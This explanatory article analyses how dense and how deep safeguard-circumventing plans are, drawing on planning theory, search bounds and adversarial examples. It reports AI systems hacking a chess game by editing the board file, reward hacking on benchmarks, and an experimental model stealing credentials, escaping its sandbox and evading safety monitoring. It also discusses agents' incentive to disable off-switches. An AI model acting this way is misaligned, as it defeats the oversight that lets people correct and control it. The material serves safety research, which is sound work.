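# How common, and how hard to find, are plans that get around safeguards?

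## What is a plan that gets around a safeguard, and why does it matter how common such plans are?

In artificial intelligence, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A chess program plans when it compares lines of play. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, plans when it works out how to make a broken program pass its tests. People who deploy such systems usually restrict them, for example with a list of forbidden commands or an off switch. Some of the plans that reach the goal do so by defeating one of these restrictions. Nobody knows in general how many plans do this, or how hard a planner has to search to find one, and much of the disagreement about how to build safe agents depends on the answer.

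Suppose someone is frying bacon, the smoke alarm goes off, and they want to finish cooking in quiet. Opening a window or turning down the heat will stop the noise after a few minutes, but taking out the alarm's battery will stop it at once. Plenty of people evidently take out the battery. *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals*, a leaflet from the American safety-testing organisation UL, reports that the alarm had missing or disconnected batteries in 46% of the home fires where an alarm was present but did not operate. It lists nuisance alarms from cooking as the leading reason people disable them. Presumably few of these people were opposed to fire safety, but the alarm interrupts cooking far more often than it warns of a fire. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), describes a 2010 poll in which 73% of respondents whose alarms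 had sounded blamed cooking, and none blamed a fire.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a program that issues them, considered as a way to reach a goal. The *plan space* is the set of all plans open to an agent in a given environment, including the great majority that achieve nothing, such as shouting at the alarm. A *safeguard* is a restriction, check or shutdown mechanism that designers place between an agent and some outcomes, like the alarm in the kitchen example. An *honest plan*, such as opening the window, reaches the goal and leaves every safeguard working. A *circumvention plan*, such as removing the battery, reaches the goal by defeating or bypassing a safeguard. It is *high-value* if it scores at least as well as the best honest plan, which depends on what the planner counts. Removing the battery scores very well if only quiet and speed count, but badly if the score includes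 the chance of dying in a fire.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Its paper, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, found that reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) often hacked the game without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers explained that normal play would not work. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports from the latest version of the paper that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and won no game normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. One of o3's methods was to edit the file that stored the board.

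The safeguard in that experiment is modest, because the game enforces the rules of chess on moves but not on changes to the file. Every honest plan loses, so any plan that succeeds by getting around the safeguard is high-value. That makes the case easy to understand, but a poor guide to how often agents cheat when they have a decent honest option. The models are also old by now.

### Many or few, short or long

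Two quantities describe the circumvention plans in a plan space. *Density* is the share of plans that are circumvention plans, with each plan weighted by how likely the planner is to come up with it. These probabilities make up the *sampling distribution*. *Depth* is the number of specific steps in the shortest circumvention plan. Both take some care to measure, but these rough definitions are enough to state the disagreement.

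One hypothesis is that plans for getting around safeguards are many and short. Designers protect against the routes they thought of, but a great many others exist, so any competent search finds one within a few steps, as the cook does. The opposite hypothesis is that such plans are few and long. Most ways of disturbing a safeguard also ruin whatever the agent was trying to do, and a plan that works needs a particular chain of steps, each useless without the rest. For example, a burglar who wants the contents of a modern vault needs the code, the second keyholder, the guards' timetable and a way out, and would not come across all of these while doing something unrelated.

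The number of plans that get around a safeguard doesn't determine how easy they are to reach, even though common things are usually easy to reach in ordinary life. If a door has a four-digit keypad, one code in 10,000 opens it, so an intruder who tries codes at random, without repeating any, needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Few plans open this door, but they are short because the intruder only has to type four digits, and an intruder who has seen the code on a sticky note needs one attempt. In a prison where a tunnel could start in any of several hundred cells and run in almost any direction, there are thousands of possible escape plans, but all of them are long because each tunnel takes months to dig.

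The mixed cases matter because they call for different repairs. The keypad can be fixed by changing the code and not leaving the new one on a sticky note. Filling in one tunnel barely makes the prison more secure, but searching every cell once a month deals with all the tunnels, including those nobody has thought of.

### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, made the main argument for why designers should care which of these situations they are in. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles he helped found, says that an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's) should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. In particular, designers should not run a system that searches for ways to hurt them and then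 rely on the search finding nothing.

The argument starts by treating an AI as a search over strategies. An AI told to put one strawberry on a plate searches for a strategy that will put one there. Suppose its designers do not want it on the Internet, so they keep its computers physically disconnected. If that is their main protection, they are counting on the AI's search for a route to the Internet to fail. Yudkowsky wants them to build an AI that would not try to use the Internet even if it had access, and to keep it disconnected anyway. He compares this to a nuclear power station, which has a containment shell even though no one intends it to melt down.

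His reason is that the search may consider a class of strategies the designers never imagined. Even if they had closed every route, they would struggle to know it. He suggests two examples, an AI that produces mobile-phone signals by modulating its memory accesses and an AI that talks its operators into letting it out, but concedes that neither would be unexpected, since a human has now written them down.

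That concession bears on how common circumvention plans are. Designers who judge them to be rare are judging from the plans that occur to them. A machine searches differently, and may quite often find a kind of plan that almost never occurs to a human engineer. The principle does not strictly depend on this, since Yudkowsky objects to running the search at all and considers it a waste of computing power even if it finds nothing. But the consequences of breaking the rule depend heavily on how many circumvention plans exist and how far the search must go to reach them.

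The rule is hard to follow, according to the Arbital entry. An agent that searches generally for ways to fetch coffee would, "by default and if smart enough", also search for ways to avoid being shut down, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Patches tend to replace one problem with another. If the designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it still wants nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever the humans want that, it wants the humans not to want it. They could try to build an AI that never thinks about the button, but a good general model of the world will probably represent the button, since it is part of the world. Yudkowsky calls implementing his own principle a major open problem.

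The coffee argument depends heavily on the condition "if smart enough". It gives a reason to expect an agent to start searching for ways around the off-switch. But it gives no estimate of how many steps ahead the agent must search to find one, and an agent that looks five steps ahead will not find a plan that needs fifty.

### What follows from each answer

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* divides the available remedies into three kinds. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right things in some domain, so that it can safely search there. Limiting it means building it so that it doesn't think or act in domains where that work is unfinished. Opposing it means assuming that it would act wrongly if it could, and trying to make sure it can't.

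If circumvention plans are short and common, opposition is close to hopeless as a main defence, because blocking one plan leaves another only a step or two away. Designers then have to build a planner that either rejects such plans when it meets them (direction) or does not generate them (limitation). Rejecting them may require less than it seems to. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, a companion entry last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky suggests that the practical target is an AI that leaves the safety measures alone and has no incentive to interfere with them, even if it is not yet enthusiastic about them.

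If circumvention plans are rare and long, limiting an agent's time, memory and tools may be enough to keep it from finding one. Yudkowsky would not be comfortable relying on such limits. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks whether a program would still behave acceptably if it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. A program fails if only ignorance keeps its behavior acceptable. This standard seems sensible for a system whose future abilities nobody can bound, but strict for an agent with two hours and no network connection, whose limits an engineer can check directly. However, limits that stop one model may not stop its successor.

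How common a plan is also affects what we can infer from an incident. A long, rare plan is much stronger evidence that the agent was trying to defeat safeguards than a short, common one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent bent on defeating safeguards would produce a certain short circumvention plan nine times in ten, and an agent merely doing its task would produce it six times in ten. Seeing that plan multiplies the odds that the agent was bent on defeating safeguards by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For a plan with fifteen specific steps, the two figures might be one in five and one in ten thousand, so seeing it would multiply the odds by 2,000.

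Something like the long case has occurred in simulation. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Anthropic model that attacked the system supplying its software packages, stole credentials for a computing cluster, moved from machine to machine, and tried to hijack the program that graded it. The attack was clearly deliberate, but it was aimed at getting a high score, and the researchers found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself.

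### Grading checks as a proxy

Grading checks are the best-measured safeguards on AI agents, while most other safeguards leave little data. When developers train or test an agent, a program usually scores its work, for instance by running a set of tests or comparing an answer with a key. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting the way a task is checked instead of doing the task. NIST, the American standards agency, observes that developers have begun to encounter it as they train models by reward on complex tasks such as software development, and that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes too. Researchers can repeat a graded task hundreds of times and count how often an agent reward hacks. They have built a series of test suites to do this, including *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026).

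Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, show how such a count works. They gave agents small prediction problems and told them to maximise the score on a public test set. In one problem, each number to predict was the sum of three parts:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first part depends on the measured features *x*, and an agent can honestly learn it. The offset *b<sub>e</sub>* depends on the person or device, *e*, that the data came from, and the features carry no information about it. But the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate each source's offset by averaging its training values. This raises the public test score, but the method is worthless on new sources, as a hidden test set of new sources would show.

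Language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking across seven agents and three such problems. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Two of the three problems had a real signal to learn, so these agents, unlike the chess players, often had a workable honest plan and did not use it.

Counts like these measure either *exposure*, meaning that an environment contains a circumvention plan, or *use*, meaning that an agent carries one out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Both models faced the same scenarios, so they had the same exposure and differed only in use. Use can also change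 within a single model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate there fell from 34% to 7%, although the way around the check was still available. A low rate of use is therefore weak evidence that circumvention plans are scarce.

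The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, claims that how a model treats grading checks reveals something about how it treats other safeguards. The Anthropic experiment gives this some support. Qi and colleagues trained their model on 80 environments they knew were hackable. Before that training, it never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in their simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it) and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring, though it appeared well behaved when there was no sign of a grader. In that model, at least, the habit of getting around graders spread to other safeguards when they prevented it from getting a score.

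Grading checks have two limits as a proxy for other safeguards. One is that people often build them carelessly. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents and found that simple exploits could defeat nearly every task in nine of them, including the widely used Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The fault was mostly in a benchmark's overall design, so a single flaw exposed almost all of its tasks. These results therefore don't show that carefully built safeguards are as easy to get around.

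The other limit is that most of the recorded ways around grading checks take less work than the task itself, and an agent loses nothing if it tries them and fails. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that breaking a test environment may be easier than solving the task inside it, and gives the example of agents that could rewrite test results by slipping code into a configuration file. One exception comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where some agents had processed about 30 million tokens (word fragments) before they suspected they were being tested and looked for the test's specification. Disabling a guarded off-switch would take an agent more steps and carry a real chance of someone noticing, and graders provide very little data on what an agent would do in that situation.

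## How can "plentiful" and "deep" be measured?

Density becomes a definite number once someone fixes the sampling distribution. People disagree about which distribution to use, but the arithmetic is the same for all of them. Call the density *p*. A single draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

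$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1 plan in 10,000 is a circumvention plan and the planner draws 10,000 plans, the chance of drawing at least one circumvention plan is about 63%. It is not 100% because the planner can draw the same plan more than once. The intruder at the keypad never tried the same code twice, and so was certain to get in by the 10,000th attempt. The formula therefore understates the risk from a planner that avoids repeating plans it has already tried.

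A short test can easily miss circumvention plans. At the same density, a developer who draws 1,000 plans from an agent has about a 90% chance of seeing no circumvention plans. If customers then draw 100,000, they should expect about ten.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such large-scale failures from small tests. For each query, they measured the probability that a model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even if most answers to that query were harmless. When each query has its own probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* queries is

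$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They found that the largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries regularly enough to extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Like the counts of reward hacking, these probabilities measure how often a model uses a plan, so they miss any plan that it thinks of and rejects.

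An average over many environments can also mislead. Suppose circumvention plans make up 1% of the plans in one environment and are absent from 99 others. The average density is 1 in 10,000, but an agent that draws 10,000 plans in a randomly chosen environment has only a 1% chance of finding one. If the density were 1 in 10,000 in every environment, the chance would be 63%.

### Rare among all plans, common among successful ones

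Suppose an agent operates a machine with ten buttons. Each plan is a sequence of twelve presses, and it succeeds if a green light is on at the end. A sensor is supposed to keep the light off until the machine has done its job. Starting with one particular sequence of eight presses makes the machine do the job. Starting with a different sequence of four presses disconnects the sensor and turns on the light. Later presses make no difference, and the two sequences begin with different buttons, so no plan can start with both.

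There are 10¹² possible plans. The circumvention sequence leaves eight presses free, so 10⁸ plans contain it. The honest sequence leaves four free, so 10⁴ plans contain it. Only 1 random plan in 10,000 disconnects the sensor, but 99.99% of the plans that turn on the light do so by disconnecting it. A planner that tries a handful of random plans will almost certainly find neither sequence, but if it keeps drawing plans until one succeeds, that plan will almost certainly disconnect the sensor.

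Suppose the designers add five required presses to the circumvention sequence, so that it needs nine. Its share of the successful plans falls to about 9%. But if 100 different nine-press sequences disconnect the sensor, their combined share climbs back to about 91%.

| Circumvention sequences | Presses each one needs | Share of all plans | Share of successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
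| 1 | 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 9% |
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 10 million | 91% |

The general rule takes one line to derive. Let *b* be the branching factor, meaning the number of actions available at each step, and let *L* be the length of a plan. A route that fixes *c* steps leaves *b*<sup>*L*−*c*</sup> ways to fill in the rest. If there are *R<sub>c</sub>* circumvention routes of *c* steps and *R<sub>h</sub>* honest routes of *h* steps, the odds that a random successful plan is a circumvention plan are

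$$\frac{R_c\,b^{L-c}}{R_h\,b^{L-h}}=\frac{R_c}{R_h}\,b^{\,h-c}$$

This counts a plan twice if it follows two routes. The length of the plan cancels out. Each extra step in a circumvention route divides the odds by *b*, so on the ten-button panel, offsetting one more step takes ten times as many routes. For an agent with 1,000 possible commands, five more steps would cancel a 10¹⁵-fold advantage in the number of routes. This would be reassuring if agents picked their commands at random, but they don't.

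The share often changes less than the density when the details of the task change. If the panel ignored wrong presses, the right ones could come anywhere in the twelve as long as they were in order. The density of the original four-press circumvention plan would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 39. But honest plans would also become more common, and circumvention plans would still make up about 99.99% of the successes.

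Such shares can be computed exactly in small formal problems. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) computes the fraction of all plans up to some length that include a given action. The paper uses "plan" only for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so the result is a share of successes. In its example, a researcher has to wake up, go to a conference and give a talk, but getting ready is optional. One of the two possible plans includes getting ready, so that action has a probability of 0.5. The same method would give the share of plans that disconnect a sensor. Counting plans is generally harder than finding one, but the paper's program can reason over trillions of them. However, it gives every plan equal weight, including those that no real planner would think of.

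*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a parallel result for an agent that chooses among situations instead of plans. The agent explores until it has seen every situation, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. Some situations are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is false. The guarantee on how badly the agent can do depends on the ratio of corrupt situations to high-reward ones, and it becomes empty if that ratio is one or more. Choosing at random among the high scorers is a decent precaution when most of them are genuine, but it would be almost useless on the original panel, where 99.99% are not.

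### Blind search and guided search

A blind search gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer, so it may need *b*<sup>*d*</sup> trials to find a particular sequence of *d* steps with *b* actions at each step. For the nine-press sequence, that is a billion trials. If one lamp on the panel lights up after the third correct press and another after the sixth, the planner can find the first three presses in at most 1,000 trials, keep them, and then find the next three and the last three the same way. The whole search then takes at most 3,000 trials.

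Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a similar example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough.

Guidance like this can reverse the odds from the previous calculation, where there was a single nine-press circumvention sequence and 91% of the successful plans were honest. If the lamps light up only along the circumvention route, a planner that follows them needs at most 3,000 trials to disconnect the sensor, while the honest sequence may still take 100 million. The planner will almost always find the circumvention first, even though it is rarer. If a single lamp lights up halfway along the honest route instead,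 that route takes at most 20,000 trials and the planner will almost always find it first. So it matters a great deal where the signs of progress are. A coding agent gets one whenever another test passes, but a password prompt normally gives none, because it rejects a guess without revealing which characters were right.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, worked out how much a search can gain in general. If an ordinary search takes time *T*, splitting it at *q* well-placed points cuts the time in the best case to roughly

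$$q\,T^{1/q}$$

With *T* at a billion and *q* at 3, this gives the 3,000 trials above. Clues can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a search has to make 100 choices between two branches, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ endings is the solution. The clues are 1,000 marked positions halfway down, of which one leads to the solution and 999 do not. A simple method finds all the marked positions and then searches below each one. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps in the worst case, which is hundreds of billions of times faster than checking about 10³⁰ endings without the clues. False clues still add steps, and the paper proves that for problems of this kind, the number of steps must grow with the total number of clues, whatever the method.

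A system can learn the clues without anyone supplying them by hand. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, trained one to recognise promising places to restart a search from how situations cluster together and from learned estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. Their method worked in complex environments where searches that generate explicit subgoals failed.

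Knowledge helps even without any visible progress, since an experienced planner tries likely actions first. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved a bound that puts depth and probability into a single formula. Their search has a guide, called a policy, that gives each possible next action a probability. Multiplying these along a plan gives the plan's probability π. The search always extends the partial plan with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, and the number of partial plans it extends before it reaches a goal is at most

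$$\min_{\text{successful plans}}\ \frac{d}{\pi}$$

where *d* is the plan's depth. For the nine-press sequence and a guide that treats all ten buttons alike, the bound is nine billion. If the guide gives each correct press a probability of one half, it is 9 × 2⁹, or 4,608. A forty-step plan whose every step the guide considers 90% likely has a bound of about 2,700. A long plan made of natural steps can thus be cheaper to find than a short plan made of odd ones, and a count of steps means little without some idea of how obvious each step is to the planner in question.

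The method was tested on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. With no guide and a limit of 100,000 positions per level, the search solved 88 levels. With a trained neural network as its guide, it solved all 1,000, searching an average of about 6,600 positions per level. The solutions averaged about 40 moves.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies the bound to language models, using the model's own probabilities as the guide. In principle, someone with access to those probabilities could calculate how much searching a particular model would need to find a particular circumvention plan. However, a language model has too many possible next steps for the search to consider them all, so it samples a few at each point, and the bound covers only plans whose steps are all in the sample. The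 tests were also on small tasks, such as stacking blocks and sorting lists.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues compared a search that works methodically outwards from the start with one that samples whole plans at random. The depth of successful plans matters more to the first, and their density to the second. Suppose every step offers two choices, and half of all thirty-step plans succeed but no shorter plan does. The methodical search checks about a billion partial plans before it reaches the first success, while random sampling needs two attempts on average, or about sixty steps. But if only one thirty-step plan succeeds, the methodical search does better, because it never tries the same plan twice.

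### Planning width

Suppose a building has twenty locked doors in a row, and the key to each door is in the room in front of it. At each door, a visitor picks up the key, unlocks the door and walks through, so reaching the far end takes sixty steps. This task is easy, although a search that chose blindly among ten actions at each step might need 10⁶⁰ trials. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) proposed a formal measure of difficulty, called *width*, by which the task also counts as easy.

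Planning programs usually describe a situation as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "door 7 is open". The width of a problem is roughly the number of facts a planner has to track together to find a shortest plan. The exact definition uses sequences of sets of facts that lead from the starting situation to the goal, where every shortest plan for reaching one set can be extended by a single action into a shortest plan for reaching the next. The width of a sequence is the number of facts in its largest set, and the width of the problem is the smallest width among these sequences. In the building, each set can be a single fact, so the width is 1.

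Stacking blocks shows how a pair of facts can become necessary. *Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tower with block A on B and B on C, where the goal is to put C on A. The planner moves A and then B to the table, picks up C and places it on A. "Holding C" is not enough as a stepping stone, because one of the shortest ways to get hold of C is to put B on A, and after that C cannot go onto A in one move. The stepping stone has to combine two facts, "holding C" and "nothing is on A", so this problem has width 2.

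Low width makes a problem easy because a simple search can exploit it. The search explores outwards from the start and throws away any situation unless it makes some combination of at most *k* facts true for the first time. With *N* facts and *b* actions, as Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, explain, it generates at most

$$b\,N^{k}$$

situations, and it will solve any problem of width *k* or less. If there are 100 facts and ten actions, that is 1,000 situations at width 1, 100,000 at width 2 and 10 million at width 3. The length of the plan does not appear in the formula at all.

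Lipovetzky and Geffner ran this search on 37,921 standard planning problems whose goal was a single fact. Averaged across problem types, the search needed *k* = 1 for 37% of them, *k* = 2 for 51%, and a higher value for less than 12%. It solved 91% of the problems within two hours each, compared with 23% for an ordinary breadth-first search, and used the goal only to check whether it had been reached.

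Circumvention plans may be harder to find than this suggests, because most of them need several things to be true at once: the sensor has to be off, the task still has to get finished, and perhaps nobody can be allowed to notice. The difficulty comes from these joint goals. Bonet and Geffner show that the width of block-stacking problems has no upper limit once the goal can be any arrangement of blocks. In the one set of computer security problems that Lipovetzky and Geffner used, 65% of the single-fact goals needed only *k* = 1, but neither of the two planners they compared solved any of the 30 full problems. If a planner can achieve the parts of a joint goal one after another, without undoing earlier ones, it can often split the problem into narrow pieces that are easy to solve. So a safeguard is harder to get around if defeating it interferes with the task.

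Knowing a problem's width would help a designer, but Song and colleagues proved that checking whether the width is below a given number is, in general, as hard as solving the problem itself. A designer can instead build a formal model of the environment and run the search with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. If a circumvention plan turns up, it is easy to find. If none does, the result is only as reassuring as the model's list of facts is complete. Few engineers would have listed "this pattern of memory accesses produces a mobile-phone signal", one of Yudkowsky's examples.

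### Rare plans can be close by

A planner often starts with all or most of an honest plan and considers variations on it. The distance to the nearest circumvention plan then matters, and it can be short even when such plans are rare. Errors in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, are a well-understood example of this. They can be rare but very close to pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

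Adding a little random noise to a picture occasionally makes a classifier mislabel it. A deliberately chosen change can cause a mistake even when it is far smaller, often too small for a person to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the second fact is unsurprising given the first.

To a computer, a picture is a list of *n* numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. Suppose also that the pictures the classifier gets wrong are those beyond a flat boundary at distance *D*. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−*D*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the probability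 that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the original picture. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at about σ√*n*, because the noise in all *n* directions adds up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is about 388σ away. The nearest error is about 167 times closer.

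The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would only about double that distance, to 4.75σ.

The formula assumes a perfectly flat boundary, which real classifiers do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it against several neural networks. The prediction was close for most pictures but well off for some. For one picture of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest error of a certain type would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that type of error found one at 0.189. An attack free to cause any mistake found one at 0.024. A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If errors occur at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

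The nearest error is still hard to hit by accident, because a random change of the same size would move almost entirely along the boundary instead of towards it. Here too, the attackers find the error by guided search. They calculate which small changes make the classifier less sure of the right label, then keep going in that direction.

Some of this carries over to plans. On the button panel, two random twelve-press plans differ in about eleven places, but changing the first four presses is enough to make any plan disconnect the sensor. If the panel allowed 1,000 presses, two random plans would differ in about 900 places, and four changes would still be enough.

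However, the comparison fails in two other ways. Partial progress towards a classifier's boundary is measurable, but three correct presses out of four may produce nothing, and there are more than three million ways to change four presses in a twelve-press plan. The errors beyond a flat boundary also fill a large region, which circumvention plans need not do. If only a single twelve-press code disconnected the sensor, 1 plan in a trillion would work, and a typical plan would be about eleven changes away from it, as far as from any other random plan. At the same error rate, the nearest mistake on the 224-by-224 picture would still be about 55 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

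The number of changes is also a poor measure of how different two plans are in practice, because the steps of a plan depend on one another, unlike the pixels of an image. If a coding agent deletes a file at step two instead of reading it, only one action has changed, but the next fifty may be useless.

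## Are such plans common because of the world or because of how the planner chooses?

When the planner pressed buttons at random on the ten-button panel, 99.99% of its successful plans disconnected the sensor. Suppose instead that a planner with a little knowledge of the job presses the next button of the honest sequence half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Once it has left that sequence, it chooses each press at random from all ten buttons. It then completes the honest sequence with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256, and the four-press circumvention sequence with probability 1/18 × 1/10³, or 1 in 18,000. Nearly 99% of its successes are therefore honest, even though the panel is the same.

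Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these calculations is the better guide to advanced AI. Some think dangerous plans outnumber safe ones by so much that the details of the planner hardly matter. Others reply that nobody can count plans without first deciding how a planner picks them.

### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in plans themselves rather than in something murky about agents or self-awareness. He imagines drawing plans at random from all those that some formal language, such as a programming language, can express, favouring shorter ones. He keeps drawing until he finds a plan that would achieve a hugely ambitious technical goal if carried out, such as fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed). Knowing only that the plan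 would work, he expects executing it to kill every human being, with very high probability.

This is the procedure from the panel, where a planner kept drawing plans until the green light came on. Favouring shorter plans usually halves a plan's probability for each extra bit (a yes-or-no choice) needed to write it down. This halving takes the place of the branching factor in the earlier odds formula, because every extra requirement makes a plan rarer by a fixed factor.

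He expects this for three reasons. First, whole-brain emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually has to acquire a lot of knowledge and technology on the way, enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan for almost any goal is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. Third, people are both a source of resources and a threat, because their bodies, food, water and air can be used and they might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan. He accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not.

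Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on course to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation made up of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks people trust plans because the plans they know are weak, or come from human brains that share much of their psychology. He doesn't think training on human text changes this, since a system can learn to predict people without working like a person, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud.

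In a follow-up a month later, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he described his expectation as a probabilistic update from many lines of evidence. A gap in the random-plan argument would therefore not refute his whole case, though it would remove one of the main reasons to think dangerous plans are dense.

### From lethal plans to circumvention plans

In the thought experiment, someone presses a button and the plan runs without any safeguard. A commenter on the post objected that such "pushbutton science" is dangerous for the uninteresting reason that it leaves out the reviews and checks that make human science safe.

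A lethal plan is therefore a circumvention plan only if designers have put a safeguard in its way and it succeeds anyway. Suppose 1,000 successful plans, drawn at random in an unguarded world, consist of 900 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones. Designers then add a safeguard that stops 99% of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. Nine harmful plans still work, all by getting past the safeguard, and they make up about 8% of the successes. If the safeguard stops only 90% of the harmful plans, 90 still work and make up about 47%. Bensinger's argument is about the 900 harmful plans that work without a safeguard. We can't infer from it how many would still work with one, because that depends on the safeguard.

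His point about removing threats supplies part of the missing step. An off-switch threatens any plan that its operators might want to stop, so plans that remove threats will tend to disable it. This is the earlier argument about the coffee-fetching agent, applied to plans instead of agents.

Bensinger argues that a dangerous sequence of actions is still dangerous if an AI only recommends it and people help to carry it out. Human reviewers are then the safeguard, and a plan gets past them if they can't work out what it will do. This seems a real worry for very ambitious goals, since a plan for a new industrial process might run to thousands of steps that all look reasonable. It is much less of a worry for a coding agent that proposes a twenty-line change.

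A circumvention plan can also be non-lethal, as when an agent rewrites a test file to get a better score. Counts of circumvention plans in ordinary environments are therefore weak evidence about how many plans are lethal. Bensinger's argument is restricted to goals that are very hard to reach, so it supports few conclusions about ordinary environments.

### Random under which distribution?

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the same discussion that anyone can describe any process for producing plans as random sampling under some prior (what earlier sections called a sampling distribution). Human planning fits that description as well as machine learning does. Pope argued that Bensinger needs to say which prior he has in mind, and how it differs from that of human learning, to reach a conclusion about doom. He saw no reason why a preference for short texts in a formal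 language should describe stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, or describe it better than it describes people.

The two planners on the panel illustrate his point. Both draw plans at random until one succeeds, but 99.99% of one planner's successful plans disconnect the sensor, compared with just over 1% of the other's. Knowing that a planner chooses at random is therefore not enough to predict how often its successful plans will disconnect the sensor.

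The user dxu asked whether it isn't enough that the priors differ, since an arbitrary prior unlike ours is unlikely to yield the plans we would make. Pope answered that people's priors also differ from one another without making everyone a mortal danger to everyone else, and that training on human data gives networks at least some human-like habits. Another commenter then suggested repairing the argument by adding that biology and culture shape people's plans, and that large neural networks lack these influences, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ.

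This is a better argument than the original because it is about real planners. But a planner can differ from people by being more scrupulous, or by being odd in ways that have nothing to do with safety. The argument still shows that a different planner would be dangerous only if dangerous plans dominate under nearly every prior that training might produce. Pope thought there was evidence both ways on whether brains and artificial networks end up with similar priors, but that it slightly or moderately favored the view that they do.

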